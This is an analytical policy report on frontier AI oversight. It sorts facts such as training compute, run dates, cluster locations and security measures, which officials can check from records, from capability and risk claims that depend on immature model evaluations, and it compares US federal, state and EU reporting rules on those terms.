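# Which facts about frontier AI development can be reported without mature evaluation science

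## Facts that can be checked without testing a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, learn a good deal about them long before anyone else does. Governments want some of that knowledge early because a new model may affect national security, crime or public services, and they need time to prepare. Some of it concerns the company's activity, such as how much computing it used, when and where it trained the model, and who could steal it. Officials can check facts like these against records and physical traces. Governments also want to know what the model can do and how much harm it might enable, but finding out requires testing the model, and the methods for doing so are still unreliable.

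### From plan to release

Before training a frontier model, the developer settles the design, gathers and filters the training data, reserves computer chips and sets dates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the expense gives companies a strong reason to estimate in advance how much computing they will need. By this stage the developer also has some expectation of how capable the model will be. A government doesn't have this information unless the company shares it, though a very large data center is hard to hide.

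The next stage is pre-training, in which software adjusts the model's weights, the vast set of numbers that make up the model, as it processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Chips networked closely enough to work on one training run form a computing cluster. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the weights are worth stealing well before the public has heard of the model.

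Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. These tests, called evaluations, examine what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies, found that researchers use "evaluation" for anything from a narrow performance protocol to an assessment of systemic risk.

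A company may use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* says policymakers know particularly little about internal deployment. Outsiders can learn more once a model is released, because they can try it themselves. Until recently, governments also didn't know a model existed until its release, when they learned of it from the company's blog post, according to Belfield (2025) in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

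Some of this information still becomes public only when a company chooses to disclose it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the delay was meant to strengthen security and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches human intentions. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. An official could confirm the new date and the transfers from a calendar and personnel files, but could not determine from them whether the model's alignment had improved.

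### Counting operations, and testing for danger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) In an example from Heim and Koessler, Nvidia's A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cluster of 100,000 chips would perform 1.9 × 10^25 in a week and take a little over five weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which several US rules start to apply. Real runs fall short of the rated speed, so five weeks is a minimum. The calculation requires the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours they ran, but no testing of the model.

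Suppose the official wants to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers choose a harmless laboratory task that they hope is similar. They recruit untrained people, randomly assign half to use the model and half to use only internet search, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes what can go wrong. The task may measure something other than the ability the researchers want to study. Their expectations may affect how they treat participants or grade the work. A real difference between the groups may not hold for other people or settings.

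Testing is also difficult because evaluators have to elicit a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A half-hearted attempt can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, still consider it an open question how to reproducibly measure AI's help with realistic biological laboratory work (Keller, Steed and Bergman, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*).

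According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. That was a reasonable precaution, but it was based on uncertainty about what the models could do, which is a very different kind of finding from a specific figure such as 1.9 × 10^25.

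### What a mature science of evaluation would need

Evaluation science means the methods that would make these tests trustworthy. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that it should have testable theories and instruments that give consistent readings and generalize beyond the laboratory, and that researchers should keep refining both. An official reading a test result would need this science to provide agreed units, a known margin of error, repeatable results, and a demonstrated link to what happens in the real world.

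Units come first because so much else depends on them. Weidinger and colleagues recall that early thermometers disagreed with one another until their makers found a reliable liquid, and that the work of calibrating them taught people what temperature was. AI has no thermometer yet. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what goes into a test score. In slightly simplified notation:

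$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, which the official cares about. The score Y also depends on the benchmark b and its version v, the prompting method p, the computing r the model is allowed to use while answering, the judge or scoring procedure j, and random error ε. If Y goes up, θ may have gone up, or one of the other factors may have changed.

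Measures of AI capability have no unit as stable as the FLOP, which is the same size in 2026 as it was in 2024. The nearest thing to a common unit is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR reports. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the number means what it seems to mean only if the tasks resemble real ones and human time predicts how hard a task is for an AI. The paper cites work from 2026 that found only a weak relationship between human time and difficulty for an AI across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The scale has also changed between versions of METR's test. Costa compared seven models measured under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a doubling of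 the horizon on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven models is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval, 1.021 to 1.390, nearly reaches 1, the value at which the two versions would differ by a constant factor.

Error is the most tractable of these problems. Statisticians know how to separate noise in a score from differences in question difficulty, and Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for AI benchmarks in a report for the US standards agency NIST. Repeating measurements is harder, partly because so few organizations make them. Of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon program. Costa does not fault METR for this, since its openness about its own limitations made the audit possible, but repeated measurements from one program cannot replace measurements from a second.

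The link between test results and real outcomes may be the slowest part of evaluation science to develop. Car safety testing earned its authority because regulators could compare their standards with the number of road deaths. Evaluators who test whether a model can help with weapons have no such count, so they have little to calibrate against. Even for ordinary uses, the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

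Governments are working on this together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. In February 2026 the network agreed on a list of key practices and open questions for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July with fuller guidance, mostly on capability tests that software can grade. It leaves out the tests that bear most directly on danger, which are those of AI agents, safeguards, behavioral tendencies and the help a model gives to human users.

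### Precision, checking and danger

People who discuss what developers should report often conflate three questions: whether the company can state a fact precisely, whether anyone else can check it, and what it implies about danger.

Training compute is a fairly precise measure, although Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that there was no standard way to count it and that people disagreed about whether to include post-training. They thought these details mattered little while the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. Compute can also be checked, because the company that owns the chips, often a cloud provider, can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, though it may not do so. Costa looked for public estimates of training compute for 27 closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and found none for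 19 of them, including every 2026 release in the sample. A government with the authority to ask for these figures could fill that gap quickly, but similar authority would not produce a reliable measure of danger.

Compute is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's loss (the error it makes in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, so the one between compute and risk is looser still. Compute does, however, predict capability better than one might expect. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of model versions to estimate the best score attainable at each level of pre-training compute, then checked the estimates against later models.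 The estimates held on four of six benchmarks, with an error in coverage below 2%, but failed in mathematics because newer models kept scoring higher with the same compute.

Extra computing when a model is used weakens the link further. A developer can let a model reason at length or try a problem many times, and *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then take only 10^24. That would put the model far below any US threshold. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sharpened its criticism of thresholds based on training compute alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned against letting compute decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The figure is still an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter of this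 kind.

Facts about AI development therefore depend on evaluations to different degrees. The address of a data center hardly depends on them at all. Counting the operations used to train a model doesn't require testing it, but the choice of 10^26 operations as a threshold for concern relied on some belief about what models trained with that much compute can do. Similarly, an inspector can establish who has access to a model's weights, but how much protection the weights need depends on how dangerous the model is. A statement such as "this model has a high level of cyber capability" depends heavily on evaluations, and its meaning is unclear even before anyone tries to check it. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that tests routinely treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means.

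### Sorting the proposals for early reporting

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to give trusted parties, such as their home governments, the information they could not publish. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later proposed a rule for quarterly reports. In a January 2025 paper, Belfield listed eight items that a company could share before a training run begins. The table sorts them by whether an outsider could check them without testing a model.

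| What the company would share | Dependence on evaluation | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of training | Independent | Schedules, and later the cluster's logs |
| Expected training compute | Independent | Chip counts and running time |
| Description of the pre-training data, such as any biological sequences, and steps against tampering | Independent | Inspection of the data and its records |
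| Expected capability level and risks | Dependent | Only by testing the model |
| How the company will monitor progress and risks during training | Mixed | Documents for the plan; tests for whether it would work |
| Location, ownership, energy source and capacity of the cluster | Independent | Site visits, property and power records, satellite images |
| Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | Independent | Inspection of premises and systems |
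| Who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long | Independent | Contracts, budgets and calendars |

The last row covers evaluations, but who holds the contract and how many weeks they have are ordinary business facts. If a company has hired no outside testers, or has given them very little time, a government can draw conclusions without waiting for any results. Similarly, an inspector can find out whether the training data contains biological sequences, though not whether they made the model dangerous. The monitoring plan is harder to classify. Its schedule can be checked from records, but its central promise is to continue only while risk stays below a threshold, and checking that requires measuring the risk.

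Several of these items are forecasts when the company files them. Once the run is over, dates and compute can be checked against the company's logs, but a predicted capability level can never be checked as conclusively. Belfield argues that reporting would be a light burden because companies already have all of this information. That is surely right for dates and locations, but for capability they have only their own prediction.

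Belfield also proposes checking the items against one another. Duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in a certain proportion, and a mismatch would prompt questions. This works best for the physical quantities. If a company reported a three-week run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 A100 chips, something would be wrong, since those chips could perform at most about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The capability forecast adds less to the comparison, because its agreement with the other items may only mean that the company used the same published formulas as the official checking it.

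Other proposals group information by subject, and so mix facts that can be checked without testing a model with facts that can't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. The first includes the compute and data for upcoming training runs and, in the cybersecurity appendix, the physical locations of data centers. It also includes model capabilities and, in the biosecurity appendix, an evaluation of the model's skill in biological science. Risks and harms include both the results of safety tests and incidents such as a theft of weights, which leave their own evidence. Mitigations include alignment techniques, whose success only tests can show, and personnel screening, which an auditor can look up.

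The grouping works well for deciding who receives which information. Only governments receive commercially sensitive details of development, while governments, independent experts and other participating developers all receive information on risks and mitigations. The grouping helps less with accidental or deliberate misreporting by developers, a problem Kolt and colleagues also raise. They suggest independent auditors and legal penalties. An auditor can quickly catch a false data-center address, but even a careful audit could miss an inflated safety claim if the tests behind it were poor.

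More recent lists have the same mixture. Charnock and colleagues sort information about internally deployed models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require, at a minimum, reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, but concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) orders its requirements in a way that better fits the state of the science. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, and regulators would demand a structured case that a run was acceptably safe only later, as the risks grew. Officials could verify the notices with existing methods, whereas a safety case would need much better tests.

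## What reporting laws and proposals ask developers to disclose

The US government first tried to make frontier developers report on their work in October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these partly by ability, as models that perform at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Applying this criterion requires testing the model, so it can't be used while a model is still being planned. The order also set thresholds of computing power, which a company can apply in advance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its reporting rule on those.

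### The federal proposal of 2024

BIS published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. The rule would have required a notice for training runs of more than 10^26 operations and for acquiring or building a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At full rated speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days. Real clusters run slower, but at a third of the rated speed the run would still take about five weeks, so a company could start and finish it between two quarterly filings.

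It therefore mattered that each notice would cover the company's plans for the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would have to list everything planned up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, plus 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS could get up to six months' notice, but only if the company planned that far ahead. If the company decided in late April to start a run in May, BIS might not hear about it until July 15.

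The first notice required no model test. Test results came in only with the follow-up questions, which had to cover four topics. Two were the company's training activities and its possession of model weights, along with the physical and digital protections around each. An inspector could check those answers against records and premises. The third was the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and those answers would have been only as reliable as the tests. The last was anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The list left out the location of computing clusters, which the executive order had required owners to report, but BIS could have asked about it anyway because the list was a minimum.

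BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, the equivalent of two or three full-time employees. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter.

The rule never took effect, although BIS had already collected similar information once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). The Biden administration had left office without publishing a final rule, so the proposal stalled until the new administration could review it, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* describes a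 second order, issued three days after the revocation, that told officials to look for actions under the old order that conflicted with the new policy.

The federal government has since relied on voluntary arrangements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine regulatory frameworks and covers events up to June 2026. It reports that after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model that April, the White House considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access. Early access helps officials test a finished model, but it doesn't tell them that a company is about to train one.

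### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, which *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes as an apparently coordinated set. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. New York finalized its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

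The three laws use the same two measures to decide who must comply. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Officials could apply both measures using chip records and financial accounts. But the reporting duties in the California and New York laws do not expressly require a developer to tell the state how much compute it used, when it plans to train, or where its clusters are.

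What the states get is mostly documents. Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters. An auditor could check five of them from documents and inspection: the use of outside standards, the process for updating the framework, security for unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and internal governance. The other five lead back to model tests. They are the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow from test results, the review of those results before release, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use. (A contract would at least show whether the developer had hired any outside assessors.)

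A company can write such a framework without testing anything, but the law also requires the company to follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff.

Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. These facts are easy to check, but officials could find most of them on the company's website. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously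 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company may publish all this on the day of release, so the report may give officials no advance notice.

A separate duty can give California information earlier. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These summaries are valuable because they can cover models the public has never seen, but their substance depends on the developer's own tests. The law requires a summary of "any" assessment but doesn't set how often assessments must happen, so a developer that carries out none in a given quarter may have nothing to summarize, unless it promised one in its framework.

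Safety incidents look more promising, because an investigator can often establish what happened without testing a model. But California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Until then, a developer would have no duty under this provision to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition but shortened the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to 72 hours. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that puts people in imminent danger.

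New York will also keep a register of companies. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's business names, contacts and main owners, and the address of every office it has in New York, but not the addresses of its data centers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services could change that, because the law lets it make rules and decide what other information the statement must contain. Whether this power covers computing clusters is untested.

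Illinois adds an annual outside audit, starting January 1, 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit. The second description better fits the engrossed version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed. Under that version, auditors examine a company's documents and internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. Auditors can do this today, though a clean report would not make up for poor tests. The engrossed bill also requires machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate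 verification of model claims", but these will make the claims easier to compare rather than verify.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties starting at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 52 of the Act as adopted in 2024 is the closest equivalent in current law to the BIS notice. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. A company that has reserved the chips for a large run usually knows before the run starts that it will cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive early.

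The Act requires developers to document more physical facts than any of the American state laws do. Developers must keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request. The file includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, where the data came from, the computing resources and time spent on training, and the known or estimated energy use. For models above the threshold, it must also describe the developer's evaluations and their results. An official could use the energy figure to check the compute figure, but has no comparable way to check the evaluation results.

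A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show by other means that it complies. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody was injured. They must also name the kinds of attacker they will defend their models against and put matching protections in place.

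The Code is more detailed about evaluations than the American laws are. Kodama and Chen list what a testing team should have, including adequate access to the model, enough staff and computing power, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. An official can confirm the 20 days by checking the dates. The Commission was due to begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

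Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) would bring much of the state model into federal law. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model but also classifies developers by revenue and AI development spending. A large developer must have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

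Under the bill, large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, publish a framework, undergo an annual compliance audit and submit quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. All frontier developers would publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill's definition of an incident improves on the state laws because it includes any unauthorized access to model weights, whether or not it causes injury. The bill imposes no general duty to give notice of a planned training run, and the registration form covers offices and owners but not clusters.

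The most ambitious part would require each of the very large developers to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Applying that standard requires an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and current tests can't provide one with a known margin of error. The drafters seem aware of this problem, since applicants for a license would have to submit their benchmarks and methods for approval, and the government would have to revoke a license once technology had made the methods obsolete. These rules would give verifiers a reason to improve their tests, but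 until they succeeded, officials would receive formal certificates based on immature methods.

### A move toward frameworks and assessments

All the later rules rely more on frameworks and risk assessments than the 2024 proposal did, though the European ones still require developers to report a substantial set of physical facts. CSIS found that every set of rules it compared required developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. All but one also required security measures. The exception was a transparency framework that Anthropic had offered lawmakers as a model. Its omission surprised CSIS, given how much a developer stands to lose if someone steals its weights.

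The contrast is only partial, since BIS also wanted red-team results and the state laws cover security and ownership, which officials can check. The role of compute changed most. The BIS proposal would have used compute to trigger reports and required developers to disclose it, whereas the state laws use it only to determine who must comply.

| Rule | What officials could check without testing a model | What depends on model tests | When the government hears |
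|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (never final) | Planned runs and clusters, possession and protection of weights | Red-team results | Up to six months before a run |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Release date, security practices, governance, incidents causing harm | Risk assessments and their results | By release; quarterly for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus owners and office addresses | As in California | As in California |
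| Illinois act (from January 2027) | As in New York, plus compliance audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Threshold notice, training compute, time and energy, security, weight theft | Evaluations and risk assessments | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Owners, spending tier, compliance audits, any theft of weights | Risk assessments and verifiers' reports | By release; quarterly for internal use |

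One reason for the change is that companies already used frameworks routinely. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature describes them as an established industry practice and objects only that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. It was easier to make an existing practice compulsory than to demand figures that companies had stopped publishing. CSIS draws a similar lesson from the state bills, noting that those that mirrored industry practice became law while the heavier ones failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. However, how easily a requirement passes is a poor guide to whether the disclosed facts are reliable, and the companies' existing practice centered on assessments that outsiders find hard to check.

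### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that duties should depend on the developer, for instance on how much it spends on AI research and development, rather than on the compute used to train a particular model. Compute thresholds go out of date as training methods change. Many of the dangers also arise from how a company works as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models. A high spending threshold exempts startups and universities, even if one of them trains an unusually large model.

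Basing a company's duties on its spending is practical for early reporting because accountants know how to verify spending. The FRONTIER Act counts AI development costs whether a company books them as an expense or as an investment, so changing its accounting method wouldn't move the company into a lower tier. Company-level duties also suit facts that aren't specific to one model, such as staffing, security, computing clusters and the share of research that AI systems carry out.

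None of the laws has a trigger based on spending alone. The state laws apply a compute threshold and then a revenue threshold, while the FRONTIER Act applies a compute threshold and then requires both revenue and spending to be above set levels. Suppose a well-funded laboratory spends $3 billion on a frontier model, sells nothing, and uses the model only for its own research. It must report safety incidents because it has trained a frontier model. But with revenue below $50 million it isn't a large developer, so it doesn't have to publish a framework, register or submit quarterly summaries. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report either, because it releases nothing. A trigger based on spending alone would cover this company, which a government concerned about secret progress would want to hear from more than from most.

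If spending triggers reporting, officials learn which companies are big enough to matter but not what those companies are about to do, so they would still need the dates and sizes of the companies' training runs.

### Collecting information before standards exist

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that reporting is useful even if regulators don't yet know what counts as safe, because they need to see what companies are doing before they can regulate it well. The proposal treated registration and reporting as a separate building block of regulation, alongside setting and enforcing standards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which held workshops on the subject, called this kind of visibility "shovel-ready", meaning that governments could start on it immediately.

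BIS justified its rule in the Federal Register by saying that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to develop them, or owned the hardware to do so. Even after a mandatory survey, BIS knew so little that its estimate ranged from zero to 15 companies.

Officials also need such facts to keep the newer laws up to date. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. According to the text in AGORA, it should aim for a definition that people outside the company can verify and that lets developers know before training whether the law applies to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the act's compute and spending thresholds at least every two years. To do either job well, officials need to know how much compute developers are using. Neither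 text requires developers to report this routinely, so officials would have to rely on public estimates, which are missing for most recent closed models.

Notices can also make later tests more useful. If CAISI knew in January that a developer would finish training in May, it could reserve specialists and agree on access before the company was under pressure to release. Once better tests exist, a record of past runs will help researchers judge whether a jump in scores came from more training or from a change in the test. These benefits come mostly from reporting dates and quantities. The case for collecting risk assessments early is weaker, because officials might give an authoritative-looking number more weight than it deserves, although a bad result would still be worth knowing.

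### Objections and replies

Critics questioned whether BIS had the legal authority for its rule, and ARI notes some controversy over its reliance on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about making sure that industry can supply the military. The Act lets the president obtain information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of the country's industrial capacity. BIS reasoned that AI models were becoming part of military aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defense. That argument supports collecting an inventory of computing clusters, which are industrial capacity in the ordinary sense, better than it supports collecting models' results on biological weapons tests. To justify collecting those results, BIS had to add that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who misuse the models. A statute written for the purpose would be the safest legal basis, and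 it would also survive a change of president.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that state bills like those in California and New York risk burdening companies far beyond the state's borders for little local benefit, which the Constitution's Commerce Clause restricts. The Trump administration agrees with the general complaint and set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. But Perault and Ramaswamy also say that Congress should govern the national AI market, so their argument is about who should collect the reports and gives no reason to abandon reporting altogether. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal law would govern. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the act aims to displace.

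Companies also worry, with some reason, about trade secrets and leaks. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it, but also proposed that companies send their notices by email. A single file with the location and defenses of every large American cluster would be an attractive target for foreign spies. The law offers some protection. The Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defense, and the state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

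Collecting less is a better protection. The start date and total compute of a run reveal little about how a model works, so a government can hold them at modest risk. Details of how a company guards its weights are far more sensitive, but the company doesn't need to hand them over. For example, the engrossed Illinois bill would let a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes and copies.

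Secrecy rules can also favor companies too much. In California, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, and only has to keep the unredacted versions for five years. The FRONTIER Act would allow the same redactions in published documents but require companies to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

The burden of reporting depends on what the government wants to know. Perault and Ramaswamy complain of complex and costly administrative processes, and verifying a company's entire approach to risk every six months could well be one. BIS estimated a much smaller burden for its rule, 5,000 hours a year across the whole industry, though BIS was also the agency that wanted the rule. Duplication is a fairer complaint. A developer that lost control of a model and caused an injury might have to file separate reports in California, New York,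 Illinois and the EU, on different deadlines. The three state laws reduce this duplication somewhat by letting a company meet their incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials may be unable to act on the reports they receive. The BIS proposal included no power to delay a training run. The state laws penalize companies for failing to file, making false statements and breaking their own frameworks, with penalties in New York of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But they don't let officials stop a dangerous model merely because a report is alarming. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and for 90 days, renewable, on a written finding of "imminent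 catastrophic risk".

A compute figure alone could not justify such a finding. The Secretary would need evidence of what the model can do or has done, and would have to defend it at a hearing if the company asked for one. The bill's strongest power therefore depends on the facts that officials are least able to establish. Milder responses need much less proof. An agency that hears in January of a run planned for April can line up testers, warn the departments that may have to deal with the result, and ask the company to fix weak security before there are any weights to steal. A risk summary that appears on the day of release comes too late for most of these steps.

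## Training compute and run timing, calculated from company records

To line up testers in January for a training run planned for April, an agency needs to know how large the run will be and when it will happen. A developer's ordinary records list the dates, and an official can calculate the run's size from the records' details of the model's design or the chips used to train it.

### Two formulas

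A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations for each of the model's parameters (its weights), a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes six per parameter per token:

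$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

P includes only the parameters that are active for a given token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. If a model activates a tenth of its parameters for each token, an official who used the total would overestimate its compute tenfold.

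The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. In a study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

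An official who doesn't know the model's design can start from the hardware instead:

$$C = N \times H \times U \times L$$

Training compute is N × H × L × U, where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilization is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips of that speed would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

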